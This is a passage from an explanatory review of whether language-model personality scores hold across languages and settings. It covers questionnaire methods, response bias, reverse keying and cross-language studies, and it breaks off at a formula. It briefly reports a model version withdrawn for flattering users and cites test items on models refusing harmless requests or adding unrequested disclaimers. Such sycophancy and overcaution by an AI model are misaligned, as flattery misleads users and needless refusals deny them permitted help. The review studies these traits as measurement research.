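# Do personality tests of language models hold across languages, long conversations and tool-using agents?

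## What a personality score for a language model is, and what it means for it to transfer

A personality score for a language model is a number computed from the model's answers, writing or actions to represent a trait such as extraversion. Most scores come from questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people. A researcher gives the model a list of statements, the model rates how well each one describes it, and a scoring key turns the ratings into one number per trait. The score doesn't show whether anything in the model resembles a human personality.

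The traits are usually the Big Five, the broad dimensions psychologists use to describe differences in personality. Openness covers curiosity, creativity and a willingness to consider new ideas. Conscientiousness covers self-control, diligence and attention to detail, and extraversion covers boldness, energy and sociability. Agreeableness covers kindness and cooperation, and neuroticism is a tendency towards anxiety, low mood and irritation. Some questionnaires reverse the neuroticism scale and report it as emotional stability.

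People rely on these descriptions outside the test. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, note that developers deliberately shape a model's character, users form expectations of how it will behave, and safety assessors want to know how likely it is to make risky choices. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o from ChatGPT because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, cite this episode as a reason for measuring such traits openly. But the typical score comes from giving a model English statements one at a time, with no other context. The person relying on the score may be writing in Korean, be forty messages into a conversation, or have given the model tools and a task that runs for hours. A score transfers when a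 value measured in one setting correctly describes the model or predicts its behavior in another.

### How a model takes a questionnaire

Studies in this area repeatedly use four families of personality inventory. The Big Five Inventory (BFI) has 44 short statements, or ten in a version for when time is short. The IPIP-NEO is free and has 300 statements, or 120 in a shorter version. The full version divides each of the five traits into six narrower facets, with ten statements per facet. The NEO-FFI is a commercial questionnaire with 60 statements covering the same five traits. HEXACO rearranges the traits somewhat and adds a sixth, honesty-humility.

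Meyer and colleagues use a now common procedure. They put each statement in a fresh chat so the model cannot see its earlier answers. They use a system message, the standing instruction that precedes the user's text, to tell the model to act as a respondent and return only one of the permitted answers. They also set the sampling temperature to zero, which makes the model give its most probable answer instead of drawing at random among likely ones. *The Narcissus Hypothesis* (2025) reproduces a typical BFI prompt, which introduces "a characteristic that may or may not apply to you", gives a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and allows only a number in reply.

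Agreement with a forward-keyed item raises the trait score, and agreement with a reverse-keyed item lowers it. On a five-point scale, the researcher therefore replaces each reverse-keyed answer with six minus that answer. The four extraversion items below come from the list in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025); the answers are invented.

| Statement | Keying | Answer | Scored as |
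|---|---|---|---|
| I am the life of the party. | forward | 3 | 3 |
| I don't talk a lot. | reverse | 2 | 4 |
| I feel comfortable around people. | forward | 4 | 4 |
| I keep in the background. | reverse | 3 | 3 |

The average, 3.5, is the model's extraversion score on this miniature test. Mixed keying also helps protect against response bias, a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale whatever the item. A model that answered 4 to all four statements would score 3.0, the midpoint.

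Research groups use the same terms but give the tests in different ways. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) first tried sending all 120 items of the shorter IPIP-NEO in one request. A DeepSeek model returned only about 50 answers and ChatGPT at most 101, so the researchers sent the items in six batches of 20. Batching saves money but lets each answer influence the next. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) presents the scale once from low to high and once from high to low, then averages the two results, because models are sensitive to the order of the options. Other groups record the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, instead of having it write an answer.

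Asking each item in a fresh chat is the cleanest of these designs because only the item can affect the answer. But it removes the preceding conversation, which is nearly always present in ordinary use.

### Reliability and validity

A test is reliable when its measurements are consistent. The usual index is Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the number of items *k* and with the average correlation between them, *r̄*:

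α = *k r̄* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r̄*)

Ten items that correlate at 0.3 on average give an alpha of about 0.81, which most psychologists would accept. These correlations are calculated across respondents, so a positive one means that people who agree with one extraversion item tend to agree with another. What counts as a respondent is less obvious with language models. Meyer and colleagues treat each of 56 models as one respondent. Other researchers take a single model, vary the prompt hundreds of times and treat each variant as a respondent. Either method can produce an alpha of 0.9, but it would reflect differences between models in the first case and between prompts to the same model in the second.

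A test is valid if it measures the trait it names. A test can be reliable without being valid, like a bathroom scale that always shows the same wrong weight. Psychologists look for convergent validity (two extraversion tests should agree), discriminant validity (an extraversion test should agree much less with a test of something else) and criterion validity (the score should relate to outcomes that theory links to the trait, such as aggression for low agreeableness).

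*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known attempt to run all of these checks on models. It later grew to cover 18 models and appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. The models came from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families, and newer models have since replaced all 18.

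To vary the responses, the researchers opened each prompt with one of 50 short biographies containing harmless details, such as a favourite holiday or a liking for home improvement. They combined these with five ways of introducing the item and five ways of presenting the scale, giving 1,250 simulated respondents per model. Each respondent took the IPIP-NEO, the BFI and 11 tests of related matters such as mood, aggression, values and creativity, so each model gave 523,750 responses in total.

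Training made the largest difference. Base models, which have learned only to continue text, failed. PaLM with 62 billion parameters produced alphas between −0.55 and 0.67, and its scores on the two personality tests correlated at 0.05. Flan-PaLM, the same size but further trained to follow instructions, reached reliabilities in the mid to high 0.90s and a correlation of 0.87 between the two tests. Among instruction-tuned models, size also helped. The correlation rose from 0.69 for the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM to 0.90 for the 540-billion-parameter one, and GPT-4o also reached 0.90. Discriminant validity was harder to achieve. The researchers wanted matching traits to correlate at least 0.40 more strongly than mismatched ones, but the gap for GPT-3.5 Turbo was only 0.28.

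The researchers then tested whether the scores carried over to writing. They instructed models to show a given trait at one of nine levels, using 104 trait adjectives with qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely". The largest model of each family wrote social media updates under the same 2,250 profiles used for the questionnaire, and a separate automated tool rated the personality in the updates. The questionnaire scores and the text ratings had an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

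That comparison favors the models, because the spread among the 2,250 profiles came from the instructions, whereas the people whose data gave the 0.38 correlation had received none. A model told to be extremely extraverted will both answer the questionnaire as an extravert and write like one. The models' correlation shows that an instruction affects both questionnaire answers and writing, which is useful for anyone who wants to give a chatbot a character, but it does not show that a model's default score predicts how it ordinarily writes. Serapio-García and colleagues confine their claim to "some LLMs under specific prompting configurations" and acknowledge that all the tests were in English and that the writing task took a single turn. In Gates Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025), Serapio-García warns that a chatbot can report high agreeableness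 on any questionnaire and still behave aggressively in real tasks.

### Self-report, observers and behaviour

Psychologists rarely rely on only one kind of evidence about a person, and the same kinds apply to models. Self-report data are the model's descriptions of itself, which are all that a questionnaire collects. Observer data are what a judge infers from the model's text. Behavioural data record what the model does when given a task.

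The judge in observer data can be a person, but is now often another language model, called an LLM judge. Findeis and colleagues give such a judge two responses to the same prompt and ask which one shows more of a trait, such as confidence. Comparing two texts is easier than rating one on an absolute scale. They then measure how much more often than chance the judge picks a particular model's response. They also define personality much more broadly than the Big Five, as any feature of a model's responses that distinguishes the model from others and is not a capability, including the use of bold type and emojis.

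To measure behaviour, Song and colleagues calculate how probable a model finds each of several prewritten replies to real users' queries. Ratings from 681 people had already linked those replies to particular traits and values. A model that gives high probability to agreeable replies scores high on agreeableness without ever describing itself. Across eight open-weight models, the long and short BFI ranked the five traits similarly (an average rank correlation of 0.77), but the long BFI's ranking agreed poorly with the one based on these probabilities (0.26). The measure is limited because the model never writes the reply itself. An agent's actions, such as deleting a file or checking its work twice, are more direct evidence of behaviour.

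Researchers have no common standard for choosing among these sources, so two studies that both report "agreeableness" may have measured quite different things. In *Modeling, Evaluating, and Embodying Personality in LLMs*, Brito, Dollis and colleagues (2025) review questionnaires, word-count methods, LLM judges and human raters, and list the lack of standardised protocols among the field's main gaps.

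### The revealed-preference test

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used an alternative to self-report that doesn't involve questionnaires. They wanted to see what happened when they trained a new character into a model, and didn't want to rely on the model's account of itself.

Their test uses a list of 144 single-word traits, such as "pedantic", "supportive" and "mystical". A system message gives the model two of them, drawn at random, and tells it to adopt one throughout the conversation without saying which. The model then answers an ordinary request from a public collection of user prompts, and an LLM judge decides from the answer which of the two traits the model adopted. After 25,000 judgements, the researchers compute an Elo rating for each trait, the kind of rating used to rank chess players. Each trial counts as a match, and the winning trait takes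 points from the loser, with more points changing hands if the loser had a high rating. The researchers ran the test with three wordings, asking the model to choose the trait it would most like to adopt, the trait that felt most like it, or a trait at random.

Before character training, three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) ranked the traits in only loosely similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. A rank correlation is 1 when two orders are the same, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other. After the researchers trained all three models towards the same "loving" character, the average correlation rose to 0.87.

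Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026), in *Same Voice, Different Lab*, applied the test to nine models from the frontier developers of early 2026, mostly the cheaper versions, including GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model went through 10,256 trials, or about 142 per trait. The models' trait rankings were fairly similar, with rank correlations between pairs of models ranging from 0.636 to 0.906 and averaging 0.763. Nearly all the models had "structured", "systematic" and "precise" near the top and "foolish" and "sycophantic" near the bottom. They differed on traits in the middle of the list, such as "poetic", "contemplative" and "playful". For GPT-5.1, creative traits had an average rating of 757, compared with about 1000 for a typical trait. Under the usual Elo formula, a trait rated 757 would beat a typical one about one time in five.

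The same study compared GPT-5.1 with the older GPT-4o. The trait rankings for the two models correlated at 0.831, but "poetic" fell from 29th place to 124th and "patient" rose from 79th to 17th. So two models can have highly correlated rankings over 144 traits and still differ greatly in the few that a user notices.

The test doesn't ask a model to describe itself, but the situation is still artificial. The model has to adopt one of two traits, so it can choose a trait it would never show unprompted if the other suits it even less. The results also depend on the judge. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge a risk of bias and circularity, and their judge, GLM 4.5 Air, was also the teacher model that produced the responses used to train the new characters. Krishna and colleagues used the same judge for all nine models. If it recognises a structured answer more readily than a humble one, it will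 inflate the "structured" score for every model and make the models look more alike than they are. Both studies ran this test on single-turn answers, so a revealed-preference profile needs evidence of transfer as much as a questionnaire score does.

### What has to stay the same

"The score holds in the new setting" can mean several things, and research on human personality has separate names for them. Mean-level stability means the average score stays the same. Psychologists usually average over a group of people; for language models, the average can be over a group of models or over many tests of one model. Rank-order stability means the respondents stay in the same order when ranked by score. The average can change while the order stays the same, as the example of three imaginary models scored for extraversion in two settings shows.

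| Model | Setting 1 | Setting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| B | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| C | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Average | 3.4 | 2.8 |

Every model scores 0.6 points lower in the second setting, but their order stays the same, with A highest and C lowest. Someone could therefore use scores from the first setting to choose the most extraverted of the three, but not to check whether a model scores above 3.0 in the second, because B does so only in the first.

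| Model | Setting 1 | Setting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| B | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| C | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Average | 3.4 | 3.4 |

Here the order of the three models has reversed, while the panel average has stayed the same. A buyer who picked A for its extraversion would have the least extraverted of the three, but a study that reported only averages would find perfect stability.

Human data show the same separation in milder form. *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* reports that average agreeableness rose by 0.72 standard deviations between the first and sixth years of study, a large shift. Students' first-year and sixth-year scores correlated at 0.50, so their ranking relative to one another was partly preserved.

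Ipsative stability means that a single respondent's traits keep the same order. Suppose model A in the first table scores 3.5 for agreeableness in both settings. It is then more extraverted than agreeable in the first setting and more agreeable than extraverted in the second, although its rank among the three models stays the same. *Stick to your role!*, a study of the values that language models express, illustrates the difference with two people. Rank-order stability means that Jack always values tradition more than Jane does, and ipsative stability means that Jack always values tradition more than benevolence. Where psychologists compare two points in time, the study compares five contexts. It correlates the orderings for every pair of contexts and averages the results, and the same method can be applied directly to languages or to stages of a conversation.

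Rank orders are unreliable when only a few models are compared. Three models can be ranked in only six ways, so the original order would reappear by chance one time in six. Elo ratings can't show whether a model has come to express every trait more strongly, because each point one trait gains is lost by another, and the average over all 144 traits stays fixed.

All these comparisons take for granted that the items work in the same way in both settings. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. In a simple model of test-taking, the answer to an item is

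answer = τ + λ × trait + noise

where λ is how strongly the item responds to the trait and τ is the answer the item attracts when the trait stands at zero. If λ is the same in two languages, researchers can compare how the trait relates to other things in each. To compare average scores they need τ to be the same as well. A translator who renders "I am the life of the party" with a slightly boastful phrase lowers τ, and respondents who are no less extraverted will agree with it less. If every item drifted by 0.6 in this way, the result would be the first table above: a uniform drop, an intact order and no change in any model's extraversion.

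Testing for invariance takes many respondents in each language, which is a problem when the respondents are a dozen models. The inventories were also built on human answers, so applying them to models already assumes invariance between people and machines. Krishna and colleagues cite work by Sühr and colleagues in which language models' answers did not show the human grouping of items into traits, even in English, before any change of setting.

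## Fifty-six models on an English inventory: is there a trait to transfer?

A personality score can transfer only if it describes the model. Before asking whether an English extraversion score holds in Korean, we need to know whether the English answers depend on extraversion or on something else, such as a habit of choosing high numbers. Meyer and colleagues examined this with 56 instruction-tuned models. Forty-six were open models with publicly downloadable weights and 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the other ten were proprietary models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and xAI.

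Every model answered the 300 statements of the IPIP-NEO in English, and the researchers compared the answers with those of 20,993 people who took the same test. The models also completed 24 measures of risk-taking, for which the researchers had data on 1,507 people. Most of these measures are questionnaire scales, but some are tasks, such as choosing between lotteries.

### Separating the trait from the bias

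The analysis rests on a simple account of what goes into an answer:

*x* = *m* + *k*(θ − *m*) + *b* + ε

Here *x* is the answer and *m* is the scale's midpoint, which is 3 on a five-point scale. θ is the respondent's level on the trait, *b* is their response bias and ε is noise. *k* now stands for the item's keying, which is +1 for forward-keyed items and −1 for reverse-keyed ones.

Without noise, the answer is θ + *b* for a forward-keyed item and 2*m* − θ + *b* for a reverse-keyed one, so only the trait changes sign. An anxious person agrees more than others with "I worry about things" and less with "I keep my cool", while a respondent who favours high numbers agrees more with both.

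This difference gives a test of which one dominates. For each respondent, take the average raw answer to the forward items, *F*, and the average raw answer to the reverse items, *R*, before any rescoring. Then see how *F* and *R* vary together across respondents. The constant 2*m* has no effect on a covariance, so

Cov(*F*, *R*) = Cov(θ + *b*, *b* − θ) = Var(*b*) − Var(θ) + Cov(θ, *b*) − Cov(*b*, θ)

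The last two terms cancel, which leaves

Cov(*F*, *R*) = Var(*b*) − Var(θ)

The covariance between forward and reverse items is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait, because those who agree with the forward items disagree with the reverse ones. It is positive if respondents differ mainly in bias.

With one more assumption, that trait and bias are unrelated across respondents, *F* and *R* both have the variance Var(θ) + Var(*b*). Their correlation is then

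ρ = (Var(*b*) − Var(θ)) / (Var(*b*) + Var(θ))

and the share of the variation that comes from bias is (1 + ρ)/2. A correlation of −1 means that all the variation is trait, 0 means an even split, and +1 means that all of it is bias.

| Trait | Correlation across 56 models | Correlation across 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | −0.75 |
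| Agreeableness | +0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | −0.82 |

The correlations have opposite signs on every trait. Bias accounts for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% of the variation between people.

Five of the models gave the same number for all 300 statements, which is pure bias. Without them the correlations fall slightly, to between +0.55 and +0.74. Many reverse-keyed items contain a "not", so Meyer and colleagues also checked whether the models were misreading negation. When they kept only the reverse-keyed items without a "not", the correlations hardly changed.

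The same equations estimate each model's trait as the midpoint plus half the difference between *F* and *R*, and its bias as half their sum minus the midpoint. By these estimates, people vary mostly in the trait and have a bias near zero, while models vary mostly in bias and cluster near the midpoint of the trait. Some models lean towards agreeing and others towards disagreeing, so sycophancy, a learned tendency to go along with the user, is a poor explanation, because it should push them all the same way. Meyer and colleagues leave the cause open.

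### How keying determines the score

Suppose a model has an extraversion of 3.0 and a bias of +0.8. Its answers average 3.8 on forward items and, because 3.0 is the midpoint of the scale, also 3.8 on reverse items. On a questionnaire with only forward items, it scores 3.8 and looks extraverted. On a balanced questionnaire, rescoring turns the reverse-item average into 6 − 3.8 = 2.2, and the overall score is 3.0, the correct value.

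The general rule follows in two steps. After rescoring, a forward item contributes θ + *b* and a reverse item contributes θ − *b*. If a proportion *p* of the items is reverse-keyed, the score is

(1 − *p*)(θ + *b*) + *p*(θ − *b*) = θ + (1 − 2*p*)*b*

Bias therefore enters the score in proportion to the imbalance of the keying. For the same imaginary model:

| Reverse-keyed items | Weight on the bias | Score |
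|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 3.80 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 3.40 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 3.08 |
| 50% | 0 | 3.00 |
| All | −1.0 | 2.20 |

A bias of this size is realistic, at least for older models. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) gave a 50-item Big Five test to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. It subtracted the average rescored answer to reverse items from the average answer to forward items, which gives 2*b* in the notation above. The difference was 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 and 0.6 for GPT-4, which implies biases of about 0.75 and 0.3.

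The formula doesn't hold near the ends of the scale. A model with a trait of 4.6 and a bias of +0.8 can't answer 5.4 to a forward item. If it answers 5 instead, its score on a balanced test is 4.4, which is 0.2 too low. For extreme respondents, balanced keying therefore replaces the bias with a smaller error.

The rule also affects how to read the figure of 81–90%, which describes variation in models' answers. Most of that variation cancels out of an IPIP-NEO score because the test is nearly balanced. The neuroticism scale has 33 forward and 27 reverse items, so bias has a weight of only 0.1. If bias makes up 84% of the variation in answers, as the correlation of +0.68 implies, it makes up only about 5% of the variation in neuroticism scores. On a test with only forward items, it would make up 84%. Balancing the test removes most of the bias from the score, but it leaves little trait variation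 to measure among these models.

Uneven keying can also create a whole personality profile. If a questionnaire has no reverse items for extraversion but is balanced for agreeableness, the model in the example appears more extraverted than agreeable even if both traits are at 3.0.

The same mechanism can make a poor test look reliable. Bias makes forward items rise and fall together across models, which raises Cronbach's alpha. After reverse items are rescored, bias moves them in the opposite direction from the forward items, which lowers alpha. Across 29 scales and tasks, Meyer and colleagues found a correlation of −0.95 between the proportion of reverse-keyed items and the average correlation among the items, compared with −0.41 for people. On scales with few or no reverse items, the models' alphas ranged from 0.85 to 0.96, which a psychologist would normally take as evidence of a coherent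 trait. On balanced scales, the average correlation among the items fell to around zero, and one task had an alpha of −0.52. The pattern held in all ten ways of asking the questions that the researchers tried, including with earlier items left visible and with the answer options reversed.

Replacing a questionnaire with a task doesn't remove the problem, because tasks have keying too. If the riskier lottery is always option B, a model that tends to pick B looks like a risk-taker. If the riskier lottery is sometimes option A, the same habit produces a mixture of risky and cautious choices.

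None of this overturns the high reliabilities that Serapio-García and colleagues reported for the IPIP-NEO. They varied the prompt to one model rather than comparing models. The test is also nearly balanced, so a directional bias would have lowered the reliabilities.

### Whether the items and traits fit

Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) tested 244 models from 49 families in *Personality Without Persons?*. They first assessed the content validity of five Big Five inventories, meaning how well the items suit what they are supposed to describe. The original items, written for people, did not reach a sufficient standard. A statement such as "I like to go to parties", for example, assumes that the respondent has a body and a social life. Items adapted for language models could reach that standard.

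The researchers then gave the best of the five inventories to all the models. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores, so knowing which model took the test helps very little in predicting the score. The 81–90% above is a share of the variation between models and doesn't measure how large that variation is. In the panel of 56, most of the variation between models was bias.

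The human factor structure did not appear either. Factor analysis looks for groups of items that rise and fall together, and in people it finds roughly five groups, the basis of the Big Five. In the 244 models, four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92. Two scales that correlate at 0.92 share about 85% of their variance, so separate scores for two of those traits would measure nearly the same thing. Sühr and colleagues had already failed to recover the five factors in 2023, and Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg could not recover the six factors of HEXACO in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024).

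One possible explanation for the merged factor is social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. Zierahn and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models scored higher on socially desirable traits than their base versions. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, found something similar when they gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects from personality to anxiety. A single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variance between models in the questionnaire scores. Models towards one end agreed more readily with statements about feelings and bodily sensations, while those towards the other end favoured statements that human raters judged socially desirable. These and four other rated properties explained only 22.1% of the differences in how strongly items were tied to the dimension.

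Balanced keying can't remove social desirability. A respondent who wants to look good agrees with "I keep my cool" and disagrees with "I worry about things", just as a calm person would. This tendency is part of θ in the equation above, so even the 10–19% of variation that Meyer and colleagues attribute to traits may partly reflect how strongly each model's training favoured presentable answers.

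Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, the group behind the 244-model study, also raised a conceptual objection in *LLMs Aren't Human* (2026). They compared models' responses to personality tests with six characteristics that define personality in people, and concluded that the responses didn't fully meet any of them.

### How far the finding reaches

The evidence is strongest for small open models and weakest for the models that most people use. Among the open models, bias correlated only weakly with the logarithm of the parameter count (−0.14 to −0.25, depending on the trait), and none of the correlations was statistically significant. The proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, significantly so on agreeableness and neuroticism. Their bias matched that of the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Meyer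 and colleagues also averaged the absolute bias over the personality and risk scales that had both kinds of item, and found 0.23 for the proprietary models, 0.48 for the open models and 0.09 for the average person.

Ten models are too few to show whether trait or bias dominates their answers. The correlations between their forward and reverse answers were positive but weaker than among the open models. With ten respondents, an observed correlation of 0.4 would be compatible with true values from about −0.3 to +0.8, so the answers could reflect mostly trait or mostly bias. Meyer and colleagues therefore treat these results as descriptive. They collected the data in April and May 2026, and developers have since released newer models.

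Both large studies have a more basic limit. They measure differences between models, and a tendency that every model shares produces no differences. If ten models all had an agreeableness of 4.2 and biases ranging from −0.3 to +0.3, bias would account for 100% of the variation in their scores, yet every one of them would be reliably agreeable. To know whether one particular model will be agreeable tomorrow, a user needs repeated measurements of that model, not a comparison with 55 others. The panel of 56 doesn't look much like this example, because its trait estimates cluster near the midpoint of the scale, but a few strong models with a settled character could easily go unnoticed among so many small ones.

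There is also direct evidence that models differ in stable ways once researchers separate out the bias. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or moral they are. They split the variation in ratings into agreement among the models about a word, a model's general lean towards high or low numbers, a model's particular reaction to a particular word, and noise. The particular reactions made up 16.9% of the variance on average. They also formed a pattern across scales, since a model's particular reactions on the other scales predicted those on a new scale better than another model's did. This result makes it hard to argue that models have no individuality to measure, but rating words is very different from measuring personality, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether these differences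 predict anything a model does in use.

Another possible remedy is to write new items. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for, and gave each one 30 times to 25 models. The answers formed five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. These factors reappeared when Contreras split the data in half, and none closely matched a Big Five trait. Guardedness was almost unrelated to the other four, which would be surprising if a single answering habit produced all the answers.

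But even these scores depended on the form of the question. Contreras had written some items as statements to rate and others as short scenarios with four possible responses. Both forms were meant to measure the same tendencies, but they ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07. The scores were also only weakly related to how people rated the models' writing. So better items can give a more coherent picture of how models describe themselves, but that picture may not hold when the format changes, even within the same language.

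### What bias does to a test of transfer

A stable bias can look like successful transfer. Suppose three models all have an extraversion of 3.0 but have biases of +0.8, +0.2 and −0.4. On an English test with only forward items, they score 3.8, 3.2 and 2.6. If their biases are the same in Korean, so are their scores. A researcher would then report perfect mean-level and rank-order stability, although the models don't differ in extraversion. This could happen with real models, because Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was fairly stable in direction and size within an inventory. The bias was less stable between questionnaires and tasks, so a score that seems to transfer from a questionnaire to its translation may still not carry over to the model's choices or actions.

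A bias that changes with language has the opposite effect and can look like a change of personality. Suppose a model's extraversion is 3.0 in both English and German, but its bias is +0.5 in English and −0.1 in German. On a test with only forward items, it scores 3.5 in English and 2.9 in German, so it seems more reserved in German. In the measurement-invariance equation, the bias shifts every item's baseline, τ, by the same amount.

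Answering habits do vary in this way. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models questions about legal texts and found that in English they leaned towards "no", even when "no" meant agreeing with the statement. In German and Polish the wording also changed the answers, but in no consistent direction. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, put moral questions to eight newer models in six languages, asking both whether an act was wrong and whether it was right, to separate the judgement from the habit. With plain yes/no questions, every model leaned towards "no" in every language, but the strength of the lean depended on the pairing of model and language, which accounted for 56% of the variance in the bias, over and above the average effects of model and language. A correction worked out for one model in English therefore can't simply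 be applied to its answers in Japanese. Neither study used personality items, so the effect on a Big Five questionnaire could differ in size.

A transfer study can guard against both errors by using a balanced test and reporting the raw averages for forward and reverse items separately in each language. In the German example, both averages would be 3.5 in English and 2.9 in German. Half the difference between them is zero in both languages, so the trait estimate stays at 3.0. Half their sum falls by 0.6, which is the drop in bias. A test with only forward items would give a single score that mixes trait and bias, and no later analysis could separate them.

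## The same questionnaire in many languages

Since 2023 researchers have translated personality questionnaires, given each version to the same model and compared the scores, but they have reached conflicting conclusions. *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (Huang, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 on the BFI in ten languages and concluded that its scores were consistent. *Do GPT Language Models Suffer From Split Personality Disorder?* (Romero, Fitz and Nakatsuma, 2024) gave the older GPT-3 a ten-item test in nine languages and concluded that it had no consistent core personality. *AIPsychoBench* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gave six models 21 questionnaires in eight languages and reported shifts of up to 20.2%. *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) had four models rank statements in six languages instead of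 rating them, and found that the models shared some patterns but not others.

The results conflict partly because the studies used different units. Huang's group used a five-point scale, Romero's used a seven-point scale, and Xie's reported percentages of the highest possible score. The table converts the largest extraversion shift from English into these percentages, except for Li's group, which scored ranks that can't be converted.

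| Study | Models compared by language | Languages | Items | Data behind each language's score | Largest extraversion shift from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 10 | 44 | 250 questionnaires | +3.4% (Korean) |
| Romero and colleagues | GPT-3 | 9 | 10 | 24 to 239 questionnaires | −15.3% (Chinese) |
| Xie and colleagues | six | 8 | 777 | five runs per model | +8.2% (Russian) |
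| Li and colleagues | four | 6 | 120 | five item groupings, each in six orders | – |

The shifts differ more than fourfold even when expressed in the same unit. Much of this gap comes from differences in the number of items, the number of prompts averaged for each result, and how researchers chose which results to report.

### Averaging over 250 prompts

Huang and colleagues combined five versions of the instruction, five wordings of the items, ten languages, five sets of labels for the answer options and two scale orders, ascending and descending. GPT-3.5 answered the BFI once in each of the 2,500 combinations, at temperature zero. The researchers used machine translation and checked a sample, in which they found a Korean version of "a little agree" that meant "hardly agree".

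They then compared the average score under each option with the average under all the alternatives. Of the 135 comparisons (27 options for each of five traits), only seven showed a difference above 0.15 points. All seven came from the wording of the items or the direction of the scale. Among the 50 language comparisons, the largest difference was 0.14, for extraversion in Korean. Rewording the items moved extraversion by as much as 0.29.

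Each of these differences compares one language with the other nine pooled, so it doesn't directly give the gap between any two languages. If *d* is the published difference, the language lies 0.9*d* from the average of all ten. Korean has a *d* of +0.14 for extraversion and English −0.05, so they differ by 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.17 points. The widest gap on any trait is about 0.22 points, between Japanese and Italian on neuroticism.

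Applying the same correction to all five traits gives almost the same profile in every language. Openness scores highest, followed by conscientiousness and agreeableness, which are nearly tied, then extraversion and finally neuroticism. So on average GPT-3.5 had good mean-level and ipsative stability across these ten languages.

An average over 250 prompts can hide large shifts in a few of them. Among the 2,500 questionnaires, 77 produced profiles far from the rest. They clustered among the Arabic and Chinese questionnaires that numbered the options from 1 for strong agreement to 5 for strong disagreement. Huang and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 had trouble matching the numbers to their meanings in those languages. If it took 5 to mean agreement, an openness score of 4.3 would become 6 − 4.3 = 1.7.

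Of the 250 Arabic prompts, 25 combine numbered options with a downward scale. If the scores from all 25 were off by a full point in the same direction, the Arabic average would move by just 0.1. The table of averages would show nothing unusual, even though anyone using that format would get a badly wrong score.

The reassuring comparison by language also covers only GPT-3.5. Across the same 2,500 combinations, GPT-3.5's scores had standard deviations of about 0.4, but GPT-4 Turbo's were between 0.72 and 0.87. Scores among people who take the BFI vary by 0.7 to 0.9. Changing the prompt therefore made GPT-4 Turbo's scores vary about as much as scores vary between people, although language was only one of the five things that changed.

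### What ten items can bear

Romero and colleagues used the Ten-Item Personality Inventory (TIPI), which has one forward-keyed and one reverse-keyed item per trait, each rated from 1 to 7. They entered the prompts by hand in GPT-3's web interface at a temperature of 0.7, so repeated answers could differ. They collected 695 complete questionnaires, from 239 in English to 24 in Catalan. GPT-3 often switched to English when prompted in an Asian language or Bulgarian, and a tenth language, Russian, produced no usable answers.

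The shifts were large, with average agreeableness falling from 6.13 in English to 3.95 in French and 3.17 in Spanish. Agreeableness ranked second of the five traits (with neuroticism reversed) in English but last in Spanish, so ipsative stability failed too. Language accounted for 61% of the variance in agreeableness and between 14% and 32% for the other traits.

A short test magnifies any change in a single item. Suppose one answer moves by two points because the translated phrase has a slightly different meaning:

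| Test | Items for extraversion | Change in the trait score |
|---|---|---|
| TIPI | 2 | 1.00 |
| BFI | 8 | 0.25 |
| IPIP-NEO, short version | 24 | 0.08 |
| IPIP-NEO, full version | 60 | 0.03 |

The Spanish drop is too big for a small change of this kind. It would take a combined shift of almost six points across two items, such as three points on each. But the score in Catalan, a closely related language whose questionnaire came from the same source, fell by only 0.48. This contrast suggests that the wording of particular items is a likelier explanation than a Spanish personality, although there were only 24 Catalan questionnaires.

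The claim of a split personality rests on a different analysis, which looks at the spread of scores within each language. If GPT-3 had one level of a trait plus some noise, its repeated scores should form a single bell curve. A mixture model asks whether several overlapping curves fit better. With two curves, the probability of a score *x* is

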